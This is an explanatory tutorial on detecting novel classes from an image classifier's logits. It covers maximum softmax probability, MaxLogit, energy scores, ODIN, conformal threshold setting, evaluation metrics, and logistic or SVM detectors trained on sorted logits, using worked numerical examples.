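# Detecting novel classes from an image classifier's logits

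## What is a novel class, and why does an ordinary classifier miss it?

Novel class detection is the task of deciding whether an image shows one of the classes in an image classifier's training set or something else. An ordinary classifier does not make this decision. For example, a classifier for 54 kinds of freshwater insect returns one of those 54 names for every photograph, even if it shows an insect missing from the list or a dead leaf. Classes with labelled training examples are the classifier's familiar classes, and any class without them is a novel class, however common it is in the world. Foxes are novel to a classifier trained only on cats, dogs and trucks.

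### From picture to predicted class

Suppose this three-class classifier receives a photograph of a fox. The network turns the pixels into a list of features, typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, each measuring how strongly some visual pattern is present. It then computes one raw score per class, the logit. The logit of class k is ℓₖ = wₖ·z, where z is the list of features and wₖ is a list of weights for that class (Dietterich, 2021, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*). A feature counts as evidence for the class if its weight is positive and against it if the weight is negative. In *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection*, Perera and Patel looked up the weights for "sand snake" in a standard network and found that the features with the largest positive weights responded to snake-like shapes.

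Say the fox gets logits of 2 for cat, 4 for dog and −1 for truck (invented numbers). A function called softmax turns these into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The exponentials are 7.39, 54.60 and 0.37, which add up to 62.36. Dividing each by the sum gives 12% for cat, 88% for dog and less than 1% for truck. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, so its output is "dog", at 88%.

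Softmax has no output here for "none of these". The probabilities for cat, dog and truck must sum to one, so any probability taken from dog goes to cat or truck. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 3 from each of the fox's logits leaves the 88% for dog unchanged. The 88% is therefore an estimate of how likely the picture is to show a dog, given that it shows a cat, a dog or a truck, and a picture of a fox doesn't meet that condition.

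A classifier seldom splits the probability evenly, a third for each class, when it sees an unfamiliar picture. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that the exponential grows so fast that a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in the probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit got an average probability of 91%.

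Softmax causes only part of the problem, so reading the logits directly would not fully solve it. Training rewards a classifier only for separating its familiar classes from each other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that learned only to tell trucks from cars. The network had no reason to learn that a dog looks like neither, so if the dog happens to share some feature that separates trucks from cars, the network may confidently classify it as a truck. Perera and Patel found a similar error in a network they trained on 128 classes of everyday objects, including calculators. When they showed it a picture of playing cards, the picture activated some of the features that count towards "calculator" and, by chance, too few of those that count against it, so the calculator logit was very high.

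### Three situations that look alike

In the fox example, the photograph is of the same general kind as the training photographs, and only its subject is new. Researchers call this semantic shift, meaning that the set of labels has changed. This is the shift that matters for novel class detection.

An image can also come from a different domain while its label stays the same, as when a cat is drawn as a cartoon or photographed with a worse camera. This is covariate shift, and flagging it is usually a mistake. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that a classifier should be robust to changes of camera or image compression, and that only a change in what matters for the task, here the object's identity, should be flagged. *COOkeD* (2025) defines the task in the same way and counts covariate-shifted images as familiar. There are exceptions, such as medical imaging,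 where a hospital may prefer a system that refuses anything unlike its training data (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field). Label and domain also often change together. For example, a photograph of a house number, given to a classifier of animals and vehicles, has both a new label and a new style.

A classifier can also mislabel an image from a familiar class, such as a blurred dog that it labels "cat". "None of these" would be wrong too, because dog is one of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting such errors as a separate problem from detecting unfamiliar images, but both can produce similar probabilities. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%. On photographs of scenes, which belong to none of the ten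 classes, the average was 72%. A middling probability could therefore mean either a mistake or an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues trace much of the confusion to mixing up uncertainty about *which* familiar label fits with uncertainty about whether any of them does. A familiar photograph with two labelled objects in it will show a lot of the first kind.

### The names of the research areas

Several research communities study these problems under different names. The table uses the definitions from Yang and colleagues and adds error detection from Hendrycks and Gimpel.

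| Name | What the system should flag | Must it also name the familiar classes? | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | Novel classes | No | Train on six of the ten handwritten digits, test on all ten |
| Open-set recognition | Novel classes | Yes | The same, with accuracy on the six familiar digits measured too |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Mainly novel classes, sometimes any shift | Usually | Train on CIFAR-10, add photographs of house numbers |
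| Error detection | Familiar images with a wrong label | Yes | Separate the right answers from the wrong ones on ordinary test images |

Researchers use these terms more loosely than the table does. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) reserve "novelty detection" for the extreme case of a single familiar class, but note that people use the names interchangeably. "Out-of-distribution" causes the most confusion. Yang and colleagues hold that out-of-distribution detection addresses the same problem as open-set recognition but is usually tested differently. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) take "out-of-distribution" to cover every kind of shift and reserve "open-set recognition" for new classes. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and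 Han (2024) go further and separate the two fields by type of shift, assigning semantic shift to open-set recognition and covariate shift to out-of-distribution detection.

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, surveyed work built on models such as CLIP, which match images to written class names. They found that researchers in this area had merged open-set recognition into "hard" out-of-distribution detection, keeping its practice of splitting one dataset into familiar and novel classes.

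So the test images are a better guide to which problem a paper measured than the name it uses. In a cross-dataset test, the unfamiliar images come from a different dataset. Dietterich considers this the easier setting, because two datasets differ in overall image statistics as well as in content. It is also less realistic, since a post office that reads handwritten digits is unlikely to receive pictures of clothing. Ahmed and Courville similarly worry that progress on such tests may partly be progress at telling datasets apart.

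### The detector as a second decision

An ordinary classifier cannot answer "none of these", so a separate output is needed. Vaze and colleagues set the problem up with two outputs. The first is the usual set of probabilities over the familiar classes, which is valid only if the image belongs to one of them. The second is a score for whether it does. A detector is the rule that turns this score into a yes or a no. Here, a higher novelty score means a more novel-looking image, and the detector flags every image whose score exceeds a threshold. Detectors are graded the same way whether the score comes from the highest probability, the highest logit or something else.

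Take six images and some invented scores for the cat, dog and truck classifier:

| Image | Truth | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | novel | 0.9 |
| Blurred dog | familiar | 0.8 |
| Horse | novel | 0.7 |
| Bus | novel | 0.4 |
| Cat | familiar | 0.3 |
| Truck | familiar | 0.1 |

With the threshold at 0.6, the detector flags the fox, the blurred dog and the horse. The *true positive rate* is the share of novel images it flags, here two of three. The *false positive rate* is the share of familiar images it flags, here one of three. If the threshold is lowered to 0.35, the detector also flags the bus, which raises the true positive rate to 100% and leaves the false positive rate at one third. Lowering the threshold further only adds false positives.

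The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random novel image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, which is the interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel use. The six images make nine such pairs. The fox outscores all three familiar images, while the horse and the bus each outscore two, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

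*Precision* is the share of flagged images that are novel, and *recall* is another name for the true positive rate. At the threshold of 0.6 both are 2/3; at 0.35 precision is 3/4 and recall is 1. Average precision summarizes all the thresholds in one number. Ahmed and Courville compute it by going down the ranking and weighting the precision at each step by the recall gained there. For the six images this gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.81. Unlike the AUROC, average precision depends on how many of the images are novel.

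This list omits plain accuracy because a useless detector can score well on it. If five images in a hundred are novel, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time.

Dietterich describes a project that assesses the health of streams by photographing and counting the insects in them. Its classifier covered the 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency, with an accuracy of about 90%. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and field samples also contain small rocks, leaves and trash. A simple estimate from 2011 put the equal error rate at 20%, meaning that at the threshold where the two kinds of error were equally frequent, the detector missed a fifth of the novel specimens and flagged a fifth of the familiar ones as novel. Dietterich concludes that, despite its accuracy on the listed insects, the classifier is unusable until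 someone deals with the novel classes. Ahmed and Courville give a medical example, the online diagnosis tool Chester, which should flag an unlisted disease rather than classify it as the nearest listed one.

### Why not add a "none" class?

The obvious fix is to add an "anything else" output to the classifier and train it on pictures of other things, so that softmax can assign probability to that output. Li and colleagues call this the most natural way to correct the mismatch between what a classifier learns and what detection needs. It works when the "anything else" pictures used in training resemble the ones that turn up later, which is rare in practice.

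They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The familiar classes were keyboard and porcupine, and the extra class was trained on pictures of cups and skyscrapers. On images from the remaining classes, the extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are close to cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. The experiment is small, and the researchers used a language model to measure closeness between the *names* of the classes, which only roughly reflects how similar things look. However, Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence on a larger scale in outlier exposure, a related method that adds no class but trains the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly on a collection of outside images. It scored almost perfectly on several small benchmarks but struggled on large ones. Their analysis attributes much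 of the early success to overlap between the outside images in training and those in the test.

Better pictures are hard to choose because "anything else" has no common look for a network to learn, as a familiar class does. The pictures that are easy to collect also tend to be the wrong ones. Perera and Patel give the example of a dog breed classifier, whose builder can download any number of pictures without dogs, but the classifier would learn little from them about an unlisted breed. In the stream project, a "none" class could plausibly handle rocks and leaves, since the same debris keeps turning up and someone can photograph it. It would help much less with the hundreds of unlisted insects, and least with those that most resemble a listed one.

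## How does a threshold on the highest probability or logit flag a novel class?

The simplest detectors compute the novelty score directly from the classifier's logits, so the classifier needs no retraining and its predictions stay the same. Researchers mostly use the highest probability, the highest logit, or a sum over all the logits called the energy. All three scores come from the same logits, but they can rank two images in opposite orders.

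### Three scores from one set of logits

The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class. If ℓₘₐₓ is the largest logit, then

MSP = exp(ℓₘₐₓ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Familiar images tend to get a higher maximum softmax probability (MSP) than unfamiliar ones, so −MSP serves as the novelty score. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as a baseline for later methods to beat.

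*MaxLogit* omits the softmax and uses −ℓₘₐₓ as the novelty score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes, many of which look alike. Such a classifier may spread the probability for a bird of a known species over several similar species, which makes the MSP low even though the image is not novel. The largest logit avoids this problem because it isn't lowered by high logits for similar species. MaxLogit also suits classifiers that can give one image several labels, which have no softmax over the classes and therefore no MSP.

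The *energy score* uses all the logits:

E = −log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) takes the name "energy" from energy-based models, which assign each input a number that is low for data like the training data and high for other data. E therefore works as a novelty score without a change of sign. The largest exponential usually makes up most of the sum, so E stays close to −ℓₘₐₓ. With K classes, E is below −ℓₘₐₓ by at most log K, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

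For the fox from the previous section, with logits of 2 for cat, 4 for dog and −1 for truck, the MSP is 0.88 and the MaxLogit score is −4. The exponentials of the logits add up to 62.36, so the energy is −log 62.36, or −4.13.

### How the scores are related

Taking the logarithm of the MSP turns the division into a subtraction:

log MSP = ℓₘₐₓ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ) = ℓₘₐₓ + E

For the fox this gives 4 − 4.13 = −0.13, and exp(−0.13) is 0.88 again.

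Adding a constant c to every logit raises both the largest logit and the log-sum-exp by c. These increases cancel in the identity, so the probabilities don't change. The MaxLogit and energy scores, however, both fall by c, which indicates a less novel image. For example, adding 10 to each of the fox's logits leaves its MSP at 0.88 but lowers MaxLogit from −4 to −14 and energy from −4.13 to −14.13.

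MaxLogit and energy therefore depend on the overall level of the logits, while the MSP does not. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the MSP a biased score. On familiar images the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so adding them, which gives the log of the MSP, cancels much of the difference from unfamiliar images. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier produced nearly identical MSPs for a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number, at 1.0 and 0.99. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, so the house number looked clearly more novel by that score.

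Liu and colleagues argue that the level of the logits carries information about familiarity because of how the classifier is trained. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and since the correct class usually has the largest logit, the energy of the training image falls. This is plausible but not guaranteed. The training loss is −log of the correct class's probability, which depends only on differences between logits, so a high overall level is a by-product of training that does not itself lower the loss. The argument also covers only familiar images. A novel image that shares many features with a familiar class can end up with low energy too, as with the playing cards that got a very high logit for "calculator".

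### When the scores disagree

Suppose we give the classifier for cats, dogs and trucks an image of a fluffy dog that looks like a cat, and then one of a rabbit, which is a novel class. The logits are again invented, and are in the order cat, dog, truck.

| | Fluffy dog (familiar) | Rabbit (novel) | Which looks more novel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 9, 8.5, 1 | 3, −1, −2 | |
| MSP | 0.62 | 0.98 | The dog |
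| MaxLogit score | −9 | −3 | The rabbit |
| Energy score | −9.47 | −3.02 | The rabbit |

The dog image has high logits for two classes, so softmax splits the probability between them. The rabbit image has only a weak logit for "cat", but its other logits are lower still, so "cat" gets nearly all of the probability. The dog's highest probability is therefore lower than the rabbit's, and an MSP detector that flags the rabbit must also flag the dog. MaxLogit and energy rank the two correctly because the dog's logits are much higher overall.

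One can just as easily construct a case where the MSP is right. A truck in thick fog might have logits of −2, −1 and 3, while a fox that looks strongly like both a cat and a dog might have logits of 6, 5.8 and −1. The MSP is 0.98 for the truck and 0.55 for the fox, so the fox correctly looks more novel. MaxLogit and energy both wrongly rank the truck as more novel, because its evidence for any class is weak. Only experiments can show which kind of case is more common.

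MaxLogit and energy usually agree, but only energy depends on the smaller logits. Suppose one image has logits of 5, 4.9 and 0, and another has 5, 0 and 0. MaxLogit gives them the same score. The MSP ranks the first as more novel, because its second class takes much of the probability. Energy ranks the second as more novel (−5.01 against −5.65), because the first image's large second logit lowers its energy, which marks it as more familiar. The identity above implies that if two images have the same ℓₘₐₓ, the one with the higher MSP must also have the higher energy.

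### The first experiments with MSP

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the MSP in 2016 on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The MNIST classifier was a small three-layer network, and the other two were larger convolutional networks. They ran each classifier on its ordinary test images and on images from other sources, then measured how well the MSP separated the two groups. The table shows some of the results.

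| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Average MSP on the unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Other handwritten characters | 0.96 | 86% |
| Digits | Printed characters | 0.85 | 92% |
| Digits | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 77% |

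Although the MSP averaged 91% on noise, it separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually got an even higher probability. The MSP was useful for *ranking* the images, even though 91% was far too high as an estimate of how likely the noise was to show the predicted digit.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against reading the probability as a confidence for this reason. A rule such as "flag anything below 50%" would have missed most of the noise. A cutoff also doesn't carry over from one classifier to another. An MSP of 80% is above the average for scenes on CIFAR-10 but below the average for every kind of unfamiliar image in the digit rows. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that measures how far the full set of probabilities is from an even split, and its results were close to those of the MSP.

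These tests provide little evidence about novel classes in the strict sense, because all the unfamiliar images were noise or came from other datasets, which makes them easier to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel did withhold classes from text classifiers. The AUROC was 0.75 with 5 of 20 newsgroup subjects withheld, and 0.95 with 12 of 52 news subjects withheld from a different collection. The difficulty seems to depend heavily on which classes are missing.

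### Temperature scaling and ODIN

A common modification of the MSP is to divide every logit by a constant T, the *temperature*, before applying softmax. At T = 1 this is the ordinary MSP. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, often set T to 1,000, which makes all the probabilities nearly equal. Liang and colleagues show that the small remaining differences rank images by the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Their method, ODIN, also shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the highest probability. This probability usually rises more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate. ODIN's score is the MSP of the altered image at the chosen temperature.

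ODIN did much better than the MSP on cross-dataset tests. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the MSP also accepted 34.7% of cropped pictures from another dataset, TinyImageNet, while ODIN accepted 4.3%. However, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset they tested on. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter, and *Generalized ODIN* (2020) later removed the need for unfamiliar images when choosing ε. A bigger limitation is that ODIN helped little with novel classes from the same dataset. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20, the MSP wrongly accepted 84.1% of the images from the withheld classes, and ODIN accepted 81.1%.

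Raising ODIN's temperature does not recover the overall logit level that MaxLogit and energy use, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, and adding a constant to every logit leaves those gaps unchanged. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) is therefore only partly right to describe a high temperature as a way of getting from softmax back to the logits, with MaxLogit as the next step. In the example above, the average gap is 4.25 for the fluffy dog and 4.5 for the rabbit, so a high temperature still ranks the dog as slightly more novel. For the energy score, Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature made detection worse, and they recommend leaving it at 1.

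### Setting the threshold from familiar images

All these scores need a threshold, which can be set without any novel images. We compute the novelty scores of familiar images held out of training and set the threshold so that 95% of those scores fall at or below it. Using training images instead would make the threshold too strict, because the network fits them closely and their scores would be too low.

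Setting the threshold from familiar validation images limits false alarms, meaning familiar images that the detector flags. Suppose there are 19 validation images and the threshold is their highest score. A new familiar image exceeds the threshold only if its score is the highest of all 20. If the new image comes from the same source as the validation images, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

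The same reasoning works for any number of images. The standard recipe, given in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), sorts the scores of N validation images from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, where α is the target false alarm rate. With 1,000 images and a target of 5%, this is the 951st score. The recipe is a form of conformal prediction. It assumes nothing about the shape of the scores' distribution, and it works with the MSP, MaxLogit, energy or any other score.

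The 5% false-alarm rate is guaranteed only while new images of familiar classes resemble the validation images. A worse camera could cause many of them to be flagged as novel, and so could an increase in the share of images from harder classes. Even when nothing changes, the 5% is an average over the familiar classes, so one class may have far more false alarms than another. This is one reason to consider a separate threshold for each class.

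Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the 5% is also an average over the validation sets someone might collect. Anyone who deploys a detector has only one such set, and the false alarm rate it gives may be higher than 5%. They give the exact distribution of this rate, which depends only on the number of images and the target. With 100 images and a target of 10%, there is a real chance that the true rate is above 15%. With 1,600 images and the same target, a rate above 12% is very unlikely. Low targets need more data. At a target of 1%, a true rate above 1.5% is still quite possible with 1,600 images. For a target of 5% and 1,000 images, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

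To be more certain of keeping the false alarm rate within a target, one can aim for a rate below it. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for a more cautious threshold that meets the target with a chosen probability, such as 90%. By the formula from Bates and colleagues, aiming for 4% with 1,000 images keeps the true rate below 5% more than nine times in ten. However, the detector then flags fewer images of every kind, including novel ones.

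### No guarantee about novel images

The threshold is set using only familiar images, so the 5% guarantee doesn't indicate how many novel images the detector will catch. For example, a detector could ignore the image and draw a random number as its novelty score. With the threshold set in the usual way, its false alarm rate would be 5%, but it would also catch only 5% of novel images.

At a given threshold, MSP can do worse than a random score. In the experiment with 80 CIFAR-100 classes, Liang and colleagues set the MSP threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. It then accepted 67% of cropped pictures of scenes, 84% of images from the withheld classes, and essentially all images of uniform random noise. A random score would have accepted about 95% of each. The AUROC for the noise was still 0.64, which is better than guessing, because the noise images tended to look more novel than the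 average familiar image. But almost none looked novel enough to fall among the most unusual 5% of familiar images, which they had to do to be rejected at this threshold.

Papers often report the share of novel images that the detector misses at this threshold, called FPR95, where lower values are better. The name is confusing because familiar images count as the positive class, so a "false positive" is a novel image that the detector labeled as familiar.

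More familiar data would not solve the problem. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which uses the same kind of threshold to raise an alarm when a learned control policy is failing, states that guaranteeing detection would require either assumptions about the unfamiliar situations or examples of failures. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no theory of learning to detect unfamiliar data can hold for every possible distribution. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. When a detector uses only logits, even pictures that look quite different to a person can overlap. For example, if a picture of a rabbit and a picture of a cat produce the same three logits, any threshold on any of these scores will flag both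 or neither.

Estimating how many novel images a threshold catches requires images from some novel classes, and the estimate may not hold for classes that are harder to tell from the familiar ones.

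## How is a logistic or SVM detector trained on logits?

The MSP, MaxLogit and energy scores each combine the logits by a fixed formula. A trained detector learns the combination from examples of familiar and novel classes. The classifier stays unchanged, and the detector turns its logits for an image into one number, which is higher when the image looks more novel. Fitting the detector is easy, but finding novel examples is harder because they must come from classes the classifier wasn't trained on.

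### Logistic regression and the linear SVM

Both methods start from a weighted sum of the logits:

s = a·ℓ + b

Here ℓ is the list of logits, a is a list with one weight per logit, and b is a constant. Training the detector means choosing a and b so that s is positive for novel images and negative for familiar ones. Logistic regression and SVMs differ in how they penalize mistakes.

Logistic regression converts s into a probability that the image is novel, q = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Its loss is −log q for a novel image and −log(1 − q) for a familiar one. This is the cross-entropy, the same kind of loss used to train the image classifier.

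A support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss. With t = +1 for novel images and t = −1 for familiar ones, the loss is

max(0, 1 − t·s)

and the SVM minimizes the average of this plus a penalty on the squared length of a. An image costs nothing once it is on the correct side with s at least 1 away from zero. The penalty favors small weights, which widen the strip between s = −1 and s = 1, so the SVM looks for a boundary with as much room as possible on both sides. The table gives both losses for a novel image.

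| s | Logistic probability of "novel" | Cross-entropy loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 1 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 3 |

The logistic output is a probability, but it is only right when the share of novel images is the same as in the fitting data. The SVM outputs a signed margin rather than a probability. The sign gives the decision, and dividing the margin by the length of a gives the distance from the boundary. *Support Vector Machines*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, warns that getting probabilities from an SVM requires an extra cross-validation step that takes a lot of computation. scikit-learn's fast linear version squares the hinge loss, which penalizes large errors more.

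None of this matters for ranking images, since s works as a novelty score in both cases. The threshold recipe from the previous section also works on s, as long as the familiar validation images weren't used to fit the detector.

### Why the order of the logits matters

The obvious input is the logits in their usual order, such as cat, dog, truck. A linear detector on this input can't compute the largest logit, and a small example (with invented numbers) shows why. Suppose clear photographs of a cat, a dog and a truck get these logits:

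- cat: 9, 0, 0
- dog: 0, 9, 0
- truck: 0, 0, 9

A novel image gets logits of 3, 3, 3. MaxLogit and the MSP both separate it from the three familiar images, since its largest logit is 3 instead of 9 and its highest probability is a third instead of nearly one. But its logits are the average of the familiar images' logits, so the detector's weighted sum for it is the average of their weighted sums. If all three familiar images score below the threshold, the novel image must too, whatever the weights are.

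Real logits seem to follow this pattern to some extent. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP's average logit is often similar for familiar and unfamiliar images, but familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and lower logits for the other classes. A weighted sum in fixed class order can measure the average, or treat a high truck logit as a sign of a familiar image, but it can't find the top logit when its class changes from image to image.

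Sorting the logits from highest to lowest solves this. Write ℓ₍₁₎ for the highest logit, ℓ₍₂₎ for the second highest and so on. The first weight now always applies to the largest logit, and several simple scores become special cases of the linear detector. For three classes the weights are:

| Novelty score | Weight on ℓ₍₁₎ | Weight on ℓ₍₂₎ | Weight on ℓ₍₃₎ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | −1 | 0 | 0 |
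| Gap between the top two, negated | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average gap to the other logits, negated | −1 | ½ | ½ |

The last row is LogitGap, the score that Liang, Hou and colleagues propose. It gives the same ranking as a softmax at very high temperature.

The MSP isn't on this list, although Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, call an SVM on the logits "a natural generalization" of a threshold on the MSP. They describe the SVM as an extra layer on top of the network's logits, with no sorting step. If that layer is linear, the example with 3, 3, 3 refutes their claim, because an MSP threshold separates those images and the SVM can't.

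Sorting the logits only partly repairs the claim. With two classes, the MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits, so a linear rule on sorted logits can reproduce any MSP threshold. With three or more classes, it can't. For example, the sorted logits 8, 6.6, 0 and 8, 5.9, 5.9 both have an MSP of 0.80, while the point halfway between them, 8, 6.25, 2.95, has an MSP of 0.85. An MSP threshold of 0.82 flags the first two and accepts the midpoint, but a linear detector that flags the first two must also flag the midpoint. In practice the difference may be small, since a linear rule can come close to the MSP when one other class takes most of the remaining probability. Still, a linear SVM that does worse than the MSP may be unable to express the better rule rather than badly fitted.

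For the nearest-neighbor detector in the same paper, by contrast, Shafaei and colleagues fit a linear SVM to the sorted distances between an image and its closest training images. A threshold on the average distance is a special case, as they note, because an average is a weighted sum.

### A detector with two features

These four images, also invented, show how a trained detector can do better than a single score. The detector uses two features, the top logit and the gap between the top two logits.

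| Image | Sorted logits | Top logit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-like dog (familiar) | 9, 8, 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Distant truck (familiar) | 5, 0, −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Wolf (novel) | 5.5, 5, −1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Tractor (novel) | 3, 0, −2 | 3 | 3 |

No threshold on the top logit separates the two groups, because the wolf's is higher than the truck's. The gap fails as well, since the tractor's is larger than the dog's. But the *sum* of the two features is 10 for both familiar images and 6 for both novel ones. With a small enough penalty on the weights, a linear SVM puts the boundary halfway, at 8, and scales its output so that all four images sit at exactly +1 or −1:

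s = (8 − top logit − gap)/2

In terms of the sorted logits, this is s = 4 − ℓ₍₁₎ + ½ℓ₍₂₎, which is halfway between MaxLogit and the top gap. The hinge loss is now zero for every image.

With these same weights, a logistic detector would give each of the two novel images a 73% probability of being novel. Doubling all the weights would raise that to 88% and lower the cross-entropy without moving the boundary. When a straight line separates the examples perfectly, scaling up the weights always lowers the cross-entropy further, so logistic regression needs a penalty on its weights too.

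We can now apply the detector to four images from the previous section, two that MaxLogit ranked badly and two that the MSP ranked badly.

| Image | Sorted logits | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffy dog (familiar) | 9, 8.5, 1 | −0.75 | familiar |
| Fox like both a cat and a dog (novel) | 6, 5.8, −1 | 0.9 | novel |
| Rabbit (novel) | 3, −1, −2 | 0.5 | novel |
| Truck in fog (familiar) | 3, −1, −2 | 0.5 | novel |

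It gets three right. The mistake on the truck is unavoidable because the truck and the rabbit have identical logits after sorting. Before sorting, the 3 was the logit for "truck" in one case and for "cat" in the other. A detector trained on the unsorted logits might have learned that trucks often get weak logits and cats seldom do.

Sorting the logits discards the information about which class each one belongs to. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) sort the logits for their detector in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*. They admit that discarding the class identities seems counterintuitive, but report that it helps in most cases.

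One can also put some of the class information back. Vinokurov and Weinshall (2016), in *Novelty Detection in MultiClass Scenarios with Incomplete Set of Class Labels*, fit a linear SVM to two features. The first is the ratio between the classifier's highest and second-highest confidence for the image. (If the confidences are softmax probabilities, this ratio is exp(ℓ₍₁₎ − ℓ₍₂₎), so it carries the same information as the gap between the top two logits.) The second is the same ratio computed from the average confidences over all training images of the predicted class. If cat images always get a fairly high confidence for "dog", a small ratio is normal for an image classified as a cat, and the SVM can account for that. On CIFAR-100, the SVM's boundary was tilted, so it did use the second feature.

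### What a kernel or a small network adds

A linear detector has a flat boundary. An SVM with an RBF (radial basis function) kernel can have a curved one. Its score is

s(x) = Σᵢ αᵢtᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where x is the new image's list of logits, the xᵢ are training examples, and the αᵢ are weights that the fitting chooses. Each training example raises or lowers the score in its own neighborhood, and γ sets how far its influence reaches. With enough examples, such a detector can approximate the MSP or the largest logit even from unsorted logits. But it has to learn the pattern separately around each class, since nothing tells it that a high cat logit and a high truck logit mean the same thing.

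A small neural network can compute a maximum exactly, because its hidden units typically output max(0, u) for some weighted sum u, and the larger of two logits is ℓ₂ + max(0, ℓ₁ − ℓ₂). Training may not find that solution, but sorting the logits first removes the need to learn it. Bahat and Shakhnarovich use a network with two hidden layers of 70 units each, trained with a cross-entropy loss that they reweight to balance the two labels. Their results were consistently worse when they used softmax probabilities instead of logits, which fits with the earlier point that softmax removes the overall level of the logits.

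The extra flexibility is risky when the novel examples used for training are unrepresentative. Shafaei and colleagues found that the more flexible a detector was, the more its accuracy fell between the kind of outlier it was fitted to and other kinds.

### Where the novel examples come from

The easiest source of novel training examples is another dataset. For instance, one can run a few thousand pictures of house numbers through a classifier of animals and vehicles, label their logits "novel" and fit a detector. Bahat and Shakhnarovich do this to detect images from a different domain. One can also make artificial examples, as Liang, Hou and colleagues do to choose how many logits LogitGap should use. They blend the features of at most 100 familiar images and add noise. Neither kind of example looks much like a new class from the same domain, such as rabbits in a collection of animal photographs.

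For that case, Bahat and Shakhnarovich use some of the familiar classes as stand-ins for novel ones. The original classifier was trained on all the familiar classes, so they train additional classifiers without some of them. Their experiment uses STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. They reserve two classes for the final test and train the original classifier on the other eight. They then train the detector as follows.

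1. Withhold two of the eight familiar classes, say cat and ship, and train a new classifier of the same design on the remaining six.
2. Run images from all eight classes through the new classifier and store the logits. The cats and ships are novel to this classifier, and the rest are familiar.
3. Do the same for every other pair of classes. Eight classes make 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs, so this takes 28 extra classifiers.
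4. Pool the logits from all 28 and fit a single detector to them.
5. Apply the detector to the logits of the original eight-class classifier.

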